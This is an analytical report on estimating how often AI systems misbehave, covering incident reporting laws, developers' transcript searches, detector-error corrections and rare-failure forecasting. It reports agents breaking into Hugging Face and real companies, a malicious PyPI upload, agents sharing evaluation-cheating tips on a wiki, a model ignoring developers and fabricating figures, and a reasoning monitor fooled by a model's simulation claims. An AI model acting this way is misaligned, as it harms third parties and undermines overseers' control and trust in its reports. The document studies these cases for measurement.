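However, the ratio does not measure how often the harm occurs. If people used the product in 3 million sessions and the other products in 10 million, reports of this harm would be equally common, at 10 per million sessions. The ratio would be 3.9 only because the product had fewer reports of everything else, 23 per million sessions compared with 90. A product that was twice as dangerous as its competitors in every respect would have a ratio of 1.

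News coverage of a specific harm also distorts the ratio. If a television story doubled the number of people who reported this harm from this product and changed nothing else, the ratio would rise to 7.7.

For AI, the method could help a regulator choose which product to investigate first, for example if an unusually large share of the reports on one chatbot concerned self-harm. The method would need many reports that identified products and classified harms in the same way.

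### Crash reports on driverless cars

Crashes of driverless cars are easier to detect than harms from medicines, because the cars' sensors record most collisions. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. The order made reporting depend much less on press interest, but it also made the count depend on NHTSA's definition of a reportable crash.

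NHTSA changed that definition in June 2025. Companies now had five days to report the most serious crashes, up from one. A minor crash of a driverless car had to be reported only if it caused more than $1,000 in property damage. A crash of a car with driver assistance no longer had to be reported just because a tow truck was needed.

Suppose a company's driverless cars had 100 reportable crashes a month under the old rules, and 30 of them caused only slight damage. If the new rules exclude those 30, the count would fall to 70 even if the driving did not improve. An analyst can avoid this false trend by applying the narrower definition to all years, provided the older reports describe the damage in enough detail. Inflation also distorts the trend, though more slowly, because repairs for the same dent eventually cost more than $1,000.

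Companies also differ in how much they learn about crashes. The operator of a driverless fleet monitors its cars closely, but the maker of a privately owned car with driver assistance may learn of a crash only if the car transmits data or somebody complains. For this reason, NHTSA warns against comparing manufacturers by raw counts, which can make the manufacturer with the best data connection appear to have the most dangerous cars.

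### Adjusting for human crashes that nobody reports

Comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers have the opposite problem, because the data on human drivers are less complete. Waymo reports even minor contacts, while most figures on human drivers come from police reports. NHTSA estimates that about 60% of crashes that only damage property, and 32% of crashes that injure someone, are never reported to the police. Comparing all of Waymo's reported crashes with police figures would therefore make human drivers look safer than they are.

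Waymo's researchers deal with this by comparing crashes of similar severity and adjusting the human injury rate upward. If the police record 68% of injury crashes, dividing their count by 0.68 raises it by 47%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) found that Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than the adjusted human benchmark. Without the adjustment, the reduction would have been 71%. If half of human injury crashes went unreported, it would have been about 85%.

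Waymo therefore has an advantage with or without the adjustment, though the adjustment changes how large that advantage is. The adjustment may be inaccurate because it applies a national average to a few cities where people may report crashes more or less often.

The police learn of nearly all very severe crashes, so these provide a check. For crashes with a suspected serious injury or death, the researchers made no adjustment. Their 2025 comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, still found an 85% reduction, but such crashes are rare, so the interval was wide, from 39% to 99%. The agreement between the results for the two kinds of crash is better evidence than either result alone.

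The researchers could do this because they had Waymo's mileage, human mileage in the same areas, and an outside estimate of how many human crashes go unreported.

### What AI laws require

AI reporting laws have a higher threshold for reporting than the crash order does. The European Union's AI Act requires reports from developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones (Article 55), and from providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants (Article 73). Both must report serious incidents as the Act defines them. According to DLA Piper (2025), such an incident must lead directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm adds that the Act leaves many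 of these terms vague or undefined.

In the United States, most requirements to report AI incidents come from state laws. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", which include injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition but give developers less time to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

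| Rule | Who reports, and what | Deadline | Start date | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models: serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice gives 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | August 2025; enforcement powers from August 2026 | No duty to publish reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems: serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest cases | August 2026 in the original timetable | No duty to publish reports |
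| California SB 53 | Frontier developers: critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 | Anonymized yearly summaries, from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers: much the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | Beginning of 2027 | No duty to publish individual reports |

Article 55, as reproduced in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, gives no reporting deadline in days. The deadlines come from the code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show how they will comply. The code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains.

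When it published draft guidance in 2025, the European Commission said Article 73 would apply from August 2026. That November, it proposed postponing the Act's high-risk requirements to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even on the original timetable, Article 73 could have produced only a few months of reports by December 2026.

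The deadlines limit only part of the reporting lag because they start when the developer learns of an incident. A 15-day limit would have done little to speed up reporting of the false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police, because most of the delay came before Anthropic detected it. Where a company must first establish that AI probably caused the harm, a known case can also go uncounted while the investigation is unresolved.

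### Incidents around the threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GovAI notes that California officials said the attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold. Fischer and Presta write that no such breakout has clearly met the threshold. A count of zero under SB 53 would therefore be weak evidence of how often models misbehave.

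OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch consider the attack reportable but warn that future incidents may not be (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026). Fischer and Presta think it arguably fell outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, because nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. The AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, which Euronews called the first test of enforcement (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

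An earlier incident was harder to classify. For roughly two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a nearly dormant German-language wiki about programming, to share tips on cheating in OpenAI's evaluations. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup page. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reports that independent researchers traced more than 15,000 edits to the agents. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported both it and unnamed employees' claims that the company had known for weeks.

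The Next Web, which puts the number of posts at about 18,000, points out that the wiki doesn't fit neatly into any of the code's categories. The agents caused no clear security breach or measurable serious harm. An analyst studying misbehavior would still want to include the case, because so many agents acted against their instructions for so long.

Without a public register, outsiders cannot be sure whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the EU. On September 7, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Nolan understood this to mean a report about the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The spokesperson may have been referring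 to the report on Hugging Face.

Euractiv also confirmed with the Commission that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a third incident. Independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted attack, so this disagreement is about what happened as well as what the law requires.

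These cases cannot provide a reporting rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many similar cases remain hidden. They do show that companies can be slow to disclose incidents they know about. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the government's Medicare statistics portal, then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked.

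### OpenAI's voluntary framework

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published rules for disclosing misalignment, its term for models that do not follow human intentions, along with six new reports. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the process. Any employee may flag a case, and safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other organizations, take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leadership.

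This covers behavior that the laws would miss. One unreleased model wrote instructions to itself to ignore messages from its developers. Another searched public software repositories for leaked access keys and used one, then invented the earnings figures it was looking for when it could not find them. Constantin (2026) notes in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that all six cases involved unreleased research models or training runs. Dividing the number of cases by the number of ChatGPT conversations would not give a meaningful rate, because no ChatGPT conversation could have produced any of them.

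The earliest incident happened in October 2025 and became public about 11 months later. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six cases as behavior the company had observed in the previous six months, which would mean that the earliest one went unnoticed for at least four months. The new deadlines would not have shortened that part of the delay. An analyst who counted incidents by publication date would also see a jump of six in one day, caused entirely by the new policy.

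OpenAI wrote that the reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs" (quoted in Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). Staff chose the cases, and they can flag only what somebody has noticed. The number of events also depends on how OpenAI groups them, since one of the six reports covers 27 separate summaries in which a model had inserted unauthorized instructions.

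### Whether any of these reports can yield a rate

The crash order comes closest to supporting a rate estimate, because companies detect nearly all the relevant crashes and miles driven are a reasonable unit of exposure. None of the AI rules described here requires developers to publish the number of sessions alongside their incidents, so outsiders would still lack the denominator needed to calculate a rate.

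Even with perfect exposure data, the rate would cover only reported incidents above a high threshold. Most jailbreaks would not count, because a jailbreak can succeed without hurting anyone. A fraud that cost one person a few hundred dollars would probably fall below the threshold too.

The EU's reports are also unlikely to form a single dataset. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, Article 73 reports go to national authorities and Article 55 reports go to the AI Office, with no requirement to combine them. Under the US laws starting in 2027, one incident could produce reports in California, New York and Illinois, and adding up the three states' figures would then count it three times.

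Lower reporting thresholds would produce more useful numbers. GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near-misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would have covered cases like the wiki. But the count would jump when the new rules took effect, so analysts would need to keep the old categories separate to compare earlier and later years.

Penalties affect how much companies report. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning and accountability among the purposes of reporting. Wei and Heim find that few systems in other industries serve both learning and accountability, because people who fear fines have a reason to stay silent. The Federal Aviation Administration therefore runs at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of aviation workers. GovAI proposes trying legal protections for AI developers that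 report early and candidly. If these protections worked, reports would rise even with no change in the models.

To tell whether a rise in reports comes from better reporting or worse behavior, a regulator would need an estimate of how many qualifying incidents go unreported, like NHTSA's estimate for crashes involving human drivers. It could get one by having auditors check a random sample of sessions, including sessions nobody had complained about. Only the developers have the records needed to draw that sample.

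## Developers' own records

Developers store transcripts of what their models did and wrote, so they can look for incidents that nobody has reported. Unlike outsiders, they also know how much their models are used in total, which is needed to calculate a rate. But the number of incidents they find depends on where they search and how well their detection software works.

### Anthropic's searches for break-ins

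On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that this disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on July 23. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The earliest dated from April.

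All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database of customer or business records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

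In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation group, Anthropic found a set of runs that the July search had missed and that also had internet access. They contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems in January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training records and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

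| | First search | Widened search |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts covered | 141,006 | About 481 million |
| Incidents | 3 | 4 |
| Separate runs involved | 6 | 7 |
| Earliest incident | April 2026 | January 2026 |
| Incidents per transcript | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 120 million |

The last row shows that a rate means little when its denominator is only the number of transcripts searched. The widened search found one more incident, but its rate is about 2,500 times lower because it added a huge number of transcripts in which a break-in was unlikely or impossible. The relevant exposure is the number of runs in which a model had instructions to attack something and could actually reach the internet, which is not given for either search.

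### What delayed the count

Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, notes that nobody discovered the January incident for about seven months, until August, although the evidence was in Anthropic's records the whole time. Once the company searched the right transcripts, it found the first three incidents within a day, so most of the delay came before anyone started looking.

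Nowcasting works badly on such data. An analyst would have had no reports from which to estimate delays at the end of June, and only three at the end of July, all from one search and with lags of no more than about four months. A correction based on those lags would not have accounted for an incident that had already gone unnoticed for half a year.

The victims could not have supplied the missing information. By July 30 Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour, but the removal did not alert Anthropic.

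Public databases can keep an early count after the developer has revised it. The OECD monitor's entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated September 1 and describes unauthorized access to three organizations between April and July. Anyone relying on it would count one incident too few and date the first about three months late.

Anthropic also changed how it classified the incidents. In July, it considered them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models had disregarded considerable evidence to the contrary and that their behavior was misaligned. An analyst could reasonably have counted none of the three incidents as misbehavior in July and all of them in September.

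### How much a clean search proves

The widened search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. This is some evidence that it works, but a search that detects only 47% of incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The test was also easy because the investigators knew what those incidents looked like before they designed the search. Reviewing a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first pass set aside would be a harder test.

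Anthropic also checked whether its newer monitoring software would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught this kind of behavior reliably. Another set, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that most concerned Anthropic. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the model's actions as harming nobody.

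Severe AI misbehavior may sometimes be harder to detect than mild misbehavior, because a model that is better at justifying its actions can do more damage and also be harder to catch. When that happens, an analyst who assumes that severe cases are overrepresented will correct the estimate in the wrong direction. That assumption fits hospital data from disease outbreaks, where severe cases are usually the easiest to find.

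The search result also applies only to incidents as severe as the first four. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. In some, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In others, it submitted sensitive forms on real websites or used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it identified had minimal impact. It described them by category without giving a total, so readers cannot count the incidents at this lower threshold.

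Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during the institute's testing. This incident is not among Anthropic's four, so a list of break-ins and similar actions by Claude models needs to draw on at least two sets of records.

All of these records come from evaluations and internal use. In the four break-ins, the models were tasked with attacking a computer and ran without Anthropic's safeguards for released products. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use and found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. These differences are a good reason not to apply either rate in the table to customers, but they are not enough to estimate a customer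 rate.

### The false police tip

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model was working on an assignment to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was on a police website about unsolved murders, and the model filled out its form, indicating that it might have information about a case.

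Anthropic told the police about the false homicide tip on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the event, and the public learned of it two days later. The police then found the tip in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator. The spam filter limited the harm, but it also removed the most likely way for anyone outside Anthropic to notice the incident.

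Anthropic detected the tip in late September, after it had published the results of its search of 481 million transcripts. Either the search did not include the transcript, or it failed to flag the tip, or the reviewers considered a false tip less severe than a break-in. Each explanation would call for a different correction.

This case has a natural denominator, the number of pages the model visited that contained a form. Because the assignment used randomly selected webpages, Anthropic could divide the number of forms the model wrongly submitted by that number. The resulting rate would apply only to that model and that assignment.

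### How OpenAI counted users in crisis

The best-known figure for customer conversations is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. To produce such estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what these conversations look like, asked outside mental health experts to review its definitions, and searched real traffic with a detection system.

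OpenAI described a trade-off between precision, the share of flagged conversations that are concerning, and recall (sensitivity). A system that flags only the most obvious cases will miss many others, and one that finds most cases will also flag harmless conversations. OpenAI accepted some false alarms to get useful recall. It called the results its best current estimates and warned that they might change materially as its methods improved.

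The announcement gives neither the sensitivity nor the specificity of the system, so outsiders cannot tell how far 0.15% might be from the true rate. Counting users makes the figure especially vulnerable to false alarms, because every message a person sends is another chance for one. If the system wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, then each week it would wrongly flag about 0.05% of users who send 50 messages a week, which is a third of the reported figure.

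OpenAI gave only relative estimates of how the model's replies had changed in real traffic. It estimated that replies that fell short of its standards decreased by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Readers cannot calculate the number of bad replies from that percentage without knowing the starting level.

### From users in crisis to harmful replies

For their estimate of how often chatbots fail US users in crisis, Mengesha and colleagues took the missing level from OpenAI's tests.

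The estimate of weekly US chatbot users starts with ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025, with figures interpolated for the other months. About 18% of these users were in the United States. ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main chatbots fell from about 75% to about 60% over the period. For January 2024, this gives 140 million × 0.18 ÷ 0.75, or about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots. The estimate for December 2025 is about 243 million.

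Multiplying by 0.15% gives about 50,000 relevant conversations a week in January 2024. Over the whole year the total is about 4 million, and for 2025 it is about 12 million. The researchers then multiplied each month's conversations by the share of bad replies that they inferred from OpenAI's tests of the default model. That share was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The results were 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025:

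**2024: 2.4 million ÷ 4 million = 60%**

**2025: 4 million ÷ 12 million = 33%**

The calculation rests on several assumptions, which matter to different degrees:

| Assumption | If it is wrong |
|---|---|
| The 0.15% share from October 2025 applied throughout both years | Both totals change, but the rate changes little |
| A user in crisis has one relevant conversation a week | Several conversations would raise the totals; a conversation that runs into a second week counts twice |
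| Web traffic shows how many people use each chatbot | The totals change |
| People used ChatGPT's default model | The rate changes, because some models did better than others |
| Other chatbots had the same problems and improved at the same time | The rate for 2025 may be too low |
| Chatbots fail as often in ordinary conversations as in hard tests | The totals and both rates are too high |

The number of users and the 0.15% share appear in both the harmful conversations and the total, so they largely cancel out of the rate. The rate for 2024 is the test result of 60%, and the rate for 2025 is an average of three test results, weighted by how much people used chatbots in each period. The calculation uses no data on replies in real conversations. If ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often as the tests, there would be 240,000 harmful conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, and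 the rate would fall from 6% to 3.3% between those years.

OpenAI's announcement allows a partial check on whether tests and real traffic move together. It compares the October version of GPT-5 with the August version in both:

| Subject of conversation | Bad replies in tests, August and October versions | Reduction in tests | Estimated reduction in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 23%, 9% | 61% | 65% |
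| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 73%, 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50%, 3% | 94% | 80% |

The two reductions are close for suicide and self-harm, which supports the method. The tests exaggerated the improvement for the other two subjects, so the same method could mislead there.

The largest drop in Mengesha and colleagues' figures came earlier, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025. Their shares imply that the October version of GPT-5 gave 87% fewer bad replies than GPT-4o. But OpenAI reports that when clinicians compared the two models on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, they found only 52% fewer. Applying that smaller reduction to everything after July would put the 2025 rate at about 43% instead of 33%. The result would be similar if ChatGPT had improved as much as the researchers assumed but other chatbots had not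 improved.

A fall in the rate is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium. Their uncertainty model gives a 10% weight to a rising rate and 32% to an unclassifiable trend. The model probably exaggerates the uncertainty about user numbers because it treats errors in the harm and exposure estimates as independent, even though the researchers calculated one from the other.

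Annual totals also don't show the decline within 2025. The researchers' inputs imply that about four-fifths of that year's harmful conversations took place before August. The monthly number would have fallen from around 660,000 in July to around 130,000 in December, even though the annual total was higher than in 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a reversal within a period.

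### The few cases in public databases

The public databases contain a handful of individual cases, compared with these millions. The AI Incident Database's two matching entries for 2024 both concern suicides. Of the 12 for 2025, six concern individual people, three report safety tests, and three are general accounts of the problem. One of the general accounts is based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, so the database lists a statistic about exposure as an incident.

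The software that Mengesha and colleagues used to read the entries also estimated how many harms each one described. Its total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025, compared with two for 2024. Nearly all the increase came from two of the general accounts. In the OECD monitor, the software found eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After removing duplicates and general accounts, the researchers were left with one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

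The estimate of 4 million counts any conversation with a sufficiently bad reply, whatever happened to the user afterward, while the databases mostly record deaths, injuries and lawsuits. The gap between 4 million conversations and six cases therefore reflects both under-reporting and the databases' much higher threshold for what counts. The ratio of about one in 670,000 is not the share of harmful conversations that get reported.

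### Correcting for detector errors

If a developer knows how often its detector makes mistakes, it can correct the share of sessions that the detector flags. Epidemiologists use the same correction for errors in the blood tests behind random antibody surveys. Flags come from two groups. The detector flags a share of the harmful sessions equal to its sensitivity, and a share of the harmless ones equal to one minus its specificity:

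**flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)**

Rearranging this equation to find the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

**true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

The top line subtracts the false alarms the detector would produce if every session were harmless. The bottom line then corrects for the harmful sessions the detector misses.

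The chatbot had 10 million sessions, of which 1,000, or 0.01%, were harmful. A detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9% flags 800 of the harmful sessions and about 10,000 of the harmless ones. The flagged share is 0.108%, almost 11 times the true rate. The formula gives (0.00108 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.999 − 1) ≈ 0.0001, which is the true rate of 0.01%.

The correction depends on knowing the specificity almost perfectly. The detector's performance is the same in every row below, and only the analyst's belief about it changes:

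| Specificity the analyst assumes | Corrected rate | Implied harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 99.89% | Below zero | Impossible |
| 99.90% (correct) | 0.010% | 1,000 |
| 99.91% | 0.023% | 2,250 |
| 99.95% | 0.073% | 7,250 |

An error of 0.01 percentage points in the assumed false positive rate would either more than double the estimate or make it negative, depending on the direction of the error. Errors in the assumed sensitivity matter much less. Assuming 70% instead of 80% would raise the estimate only from 0.010% to 0.011%.

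To measure the specificity to within 0.01 percentage points, the developer would have to test the detector on about 380,000 sessions known to be harmless. Even then, the estimate could fall anywhere from zero to more than twice the true rate. The specificity also changes with how people use the product. If users began writing more crime fiction, and one more harmless session in 10,000 set off the detector as a result, the corrected rate would double with no increase in harm.

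The same correction works well for common events. Suppose a developer has already identified a set of conversations with people in crisis, and 30% of them contain a bad reply. A detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% would flag 27.5% of the conversations. If the developer mistakenly believed the specificity was 96%, the corrected rate would be 31% instead of 30%, even though this error is a hundred times larger than the one that doubled the estimate above. The formula is therefore safer for measuring how often a model fails in a known group of difficult conversations than for searching all traffic for rare failures.

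The formula also assumes that the sensitivity measured on known cases applies to unknown ones. This is doubtful for jailbreaks and for the kind of misbehavior in the Mythos 5 incident. A user who disguises a request to get past a model's refusals may also get it past the detector, and the known cases are only the ones that somebody found.

### Auditing flagged and unflagged sessions

Instead of relying on an earlier measurement of the detector's accuracy, a developer can have reviewers check random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged sessions. The true rate is then:

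**true rate = flagged share × harmful share of flagged sessions + unflagged share × harmful share of unflagged sessions**

In the example, the detector flags about 10,800 sessions. If reviewers checked a random 1,000 of them, they would find about 74 harmful ones. Scaling up gives an estimate of 800 harmful sessions among those flagged, with a margin of about 175 either way. This estimate excludes false alarms, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the detector's specificity.

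A developer that stopped there would miss the other 200 harmful sessions. More seriously, it would not know whether it had missed 200 or 20,000, because only the second sample can provide information about what the detector failed to flag.

The second sample has to be large because only about one in 50,000 unflagged sessions is harmful (200 in almost 10 million). If reviewers checked 10,000 unflagged sessions, they would probably find no harmful ones, which would be compatible with as many as 3,000 among all unflagged sessions. If they checked 100,000, they would find two on average. Finding two would suggest a total of 200, but the interval would run from about 25 to 720. Adding the 800 flagged cases gives a useful range of roughly 800 to 1,500 harmful sessions, far narrower than the one from the Rogan-Gladen formula.

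A detector that scores sessions instead of only flagging them can make the audit more efficient. Suppose the 100,000 sessions that scored just below the threshold contain 150 of the 200 missed cases. Reviewers who checked 10,000 of these sessions would find about 15 cases, enough to estimate the 150 fairly well. They would still need to sample the lowest-scoring sessions, because a harmful session with no signs the detector can pick up would be among them.

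Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly judged one harmless session in 1,000 to be harmful, then in a sample of 100,000 unflagged sessions with two real cases, they would add about 100 false ones. A second reviewer should therefore check every session the first marks as harmful. For some harms, even experts disagree. The clinicians who judged replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so a rate of bad replies depends partly on who judges them.

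### Why account bans track detection effort

Developers also ban accounts for misuse. A count of bans looks like a count of abusive users, but it depends on how hard the developer searches and what it chooses to punish:

**bans = abusive accounts × share detected × share of those banned + mistaken bans**

Suppose 10,000 accounts misuse a chatbot every quarter, and the developer detects and bans 10% of them, so it reports 1,000 bans. A better detector then raises the share to 30%, and the developer reports 3,000 bans even though misuse hasn't changed. If the prospect of a ban deterred some people, misuse could fall while the number of bans rose.

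A new detector can also cause a temporary surge in bans. A developer that runs the detector over a year of old records will ban accounts for misuse that happened months earlier, and all of those bans will appear in the same quarter. Dating each ban by when the misuse happened would remove this distortion, but the latest quarters would then look too low until the developer finished searching them.

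The number of bans is an imprecise measure of how many people misuse a model and how much harm they do. Someone who opens five new accounts after a ban can add five more bans to the total. A ban for sending spam would count the same as OpenAI's ban of the account it later linked to the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A fall in bans is also hard to interpret, because abusive users may have moved to another company's model or learned to avoid detection.

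A developer can separate some of these explanations by keeping the old detector running alongside the new one. If the old detector still flags about 1,000 accounts as abusive, the increase to 3,000 probably comes from better detection. If it now flags 2,000, either misuse has grown or the detector is flagging ordinary users more often. Reviewing a random sample of those accounts would help show which.

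## Tests and attack experiments

Controlled tests avoid some of the problems with reports and records. A developer knows how many tests it ran and can check every result, so no failure is left out or reported late. But real failures may be too rare to appear in a test of practical size, and the tests may not resemble real use.

### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^3000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.1%. Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the *rule of three*:

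**upper limit on the rate = 3 ÷ number of tests without a failure**

At a rate of 0.1%, 100 million sessions would include 100,000 failures. The chatbot in the earlier examples, which behaves harmfully in 1 session in 10,000, would have about a 74% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10 million would take 30 million tests without a failure.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and randomly sampled from real sessions. Thirty replies to each of 100 prompts provide less information than one reply to each of 3,000 different prompts. If a model fails only on a kind of prompt that makes up 1% of real use, a random set of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind, in which case repeating the prompts will not reveal the failure.

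Some standard methods of calculating uncertainty also fail when every observed result is zero. The bootstrap repeatedly resamples the observed results, so it can only produce more zeros. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives a jailbreak testing example in which the bootstrap interval ran from 0% to 0%, although the exact upper limit was 3.6%.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A model's replies to the same query vary, so a query that got a safe reply once may get a harmful one the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a query produces the harmful behavior the query's *elicitation probability*. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 and one of 1 in a billion would both almost certainly pass a single test, but the first is much more worrying.

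The researchers begin by measuring the elicitation probability of every query in a test set. With 1,000 queries, about 1 query in 1,000 reaches the largest value, and about 1 in 100 reaches the tenth largest. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

**log(share of queries with a higher score) = a × score + b**

Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs, gives reason to expect such a line at the top of many but not all distributions. Extending the line shows how dangerous the worst of 100,000 or a million queries is likely to be.

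For example, suppose 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 1,000,000, or 10^−6, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of queries:

| Share of queries | Elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
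| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably see no failures, but a million queries would probably include one that fails about once in 15 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using automatically generated queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, because this takes much less computation than sampling thousands of replies. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against larger sets, usually of 10,000 to 90,000. In a separate experiment, they gave a model varied system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) and asked multiple-choice questions in which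 one answer was misaligned, such as choosing to seek power. For comparison, they made forecasts by fitting a standard curve to all the queries instead of only the top ten.

| Quantity forecast | Average error, top ten | Average error, all queries |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the larger set | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
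| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 20-fold | 300-fold |
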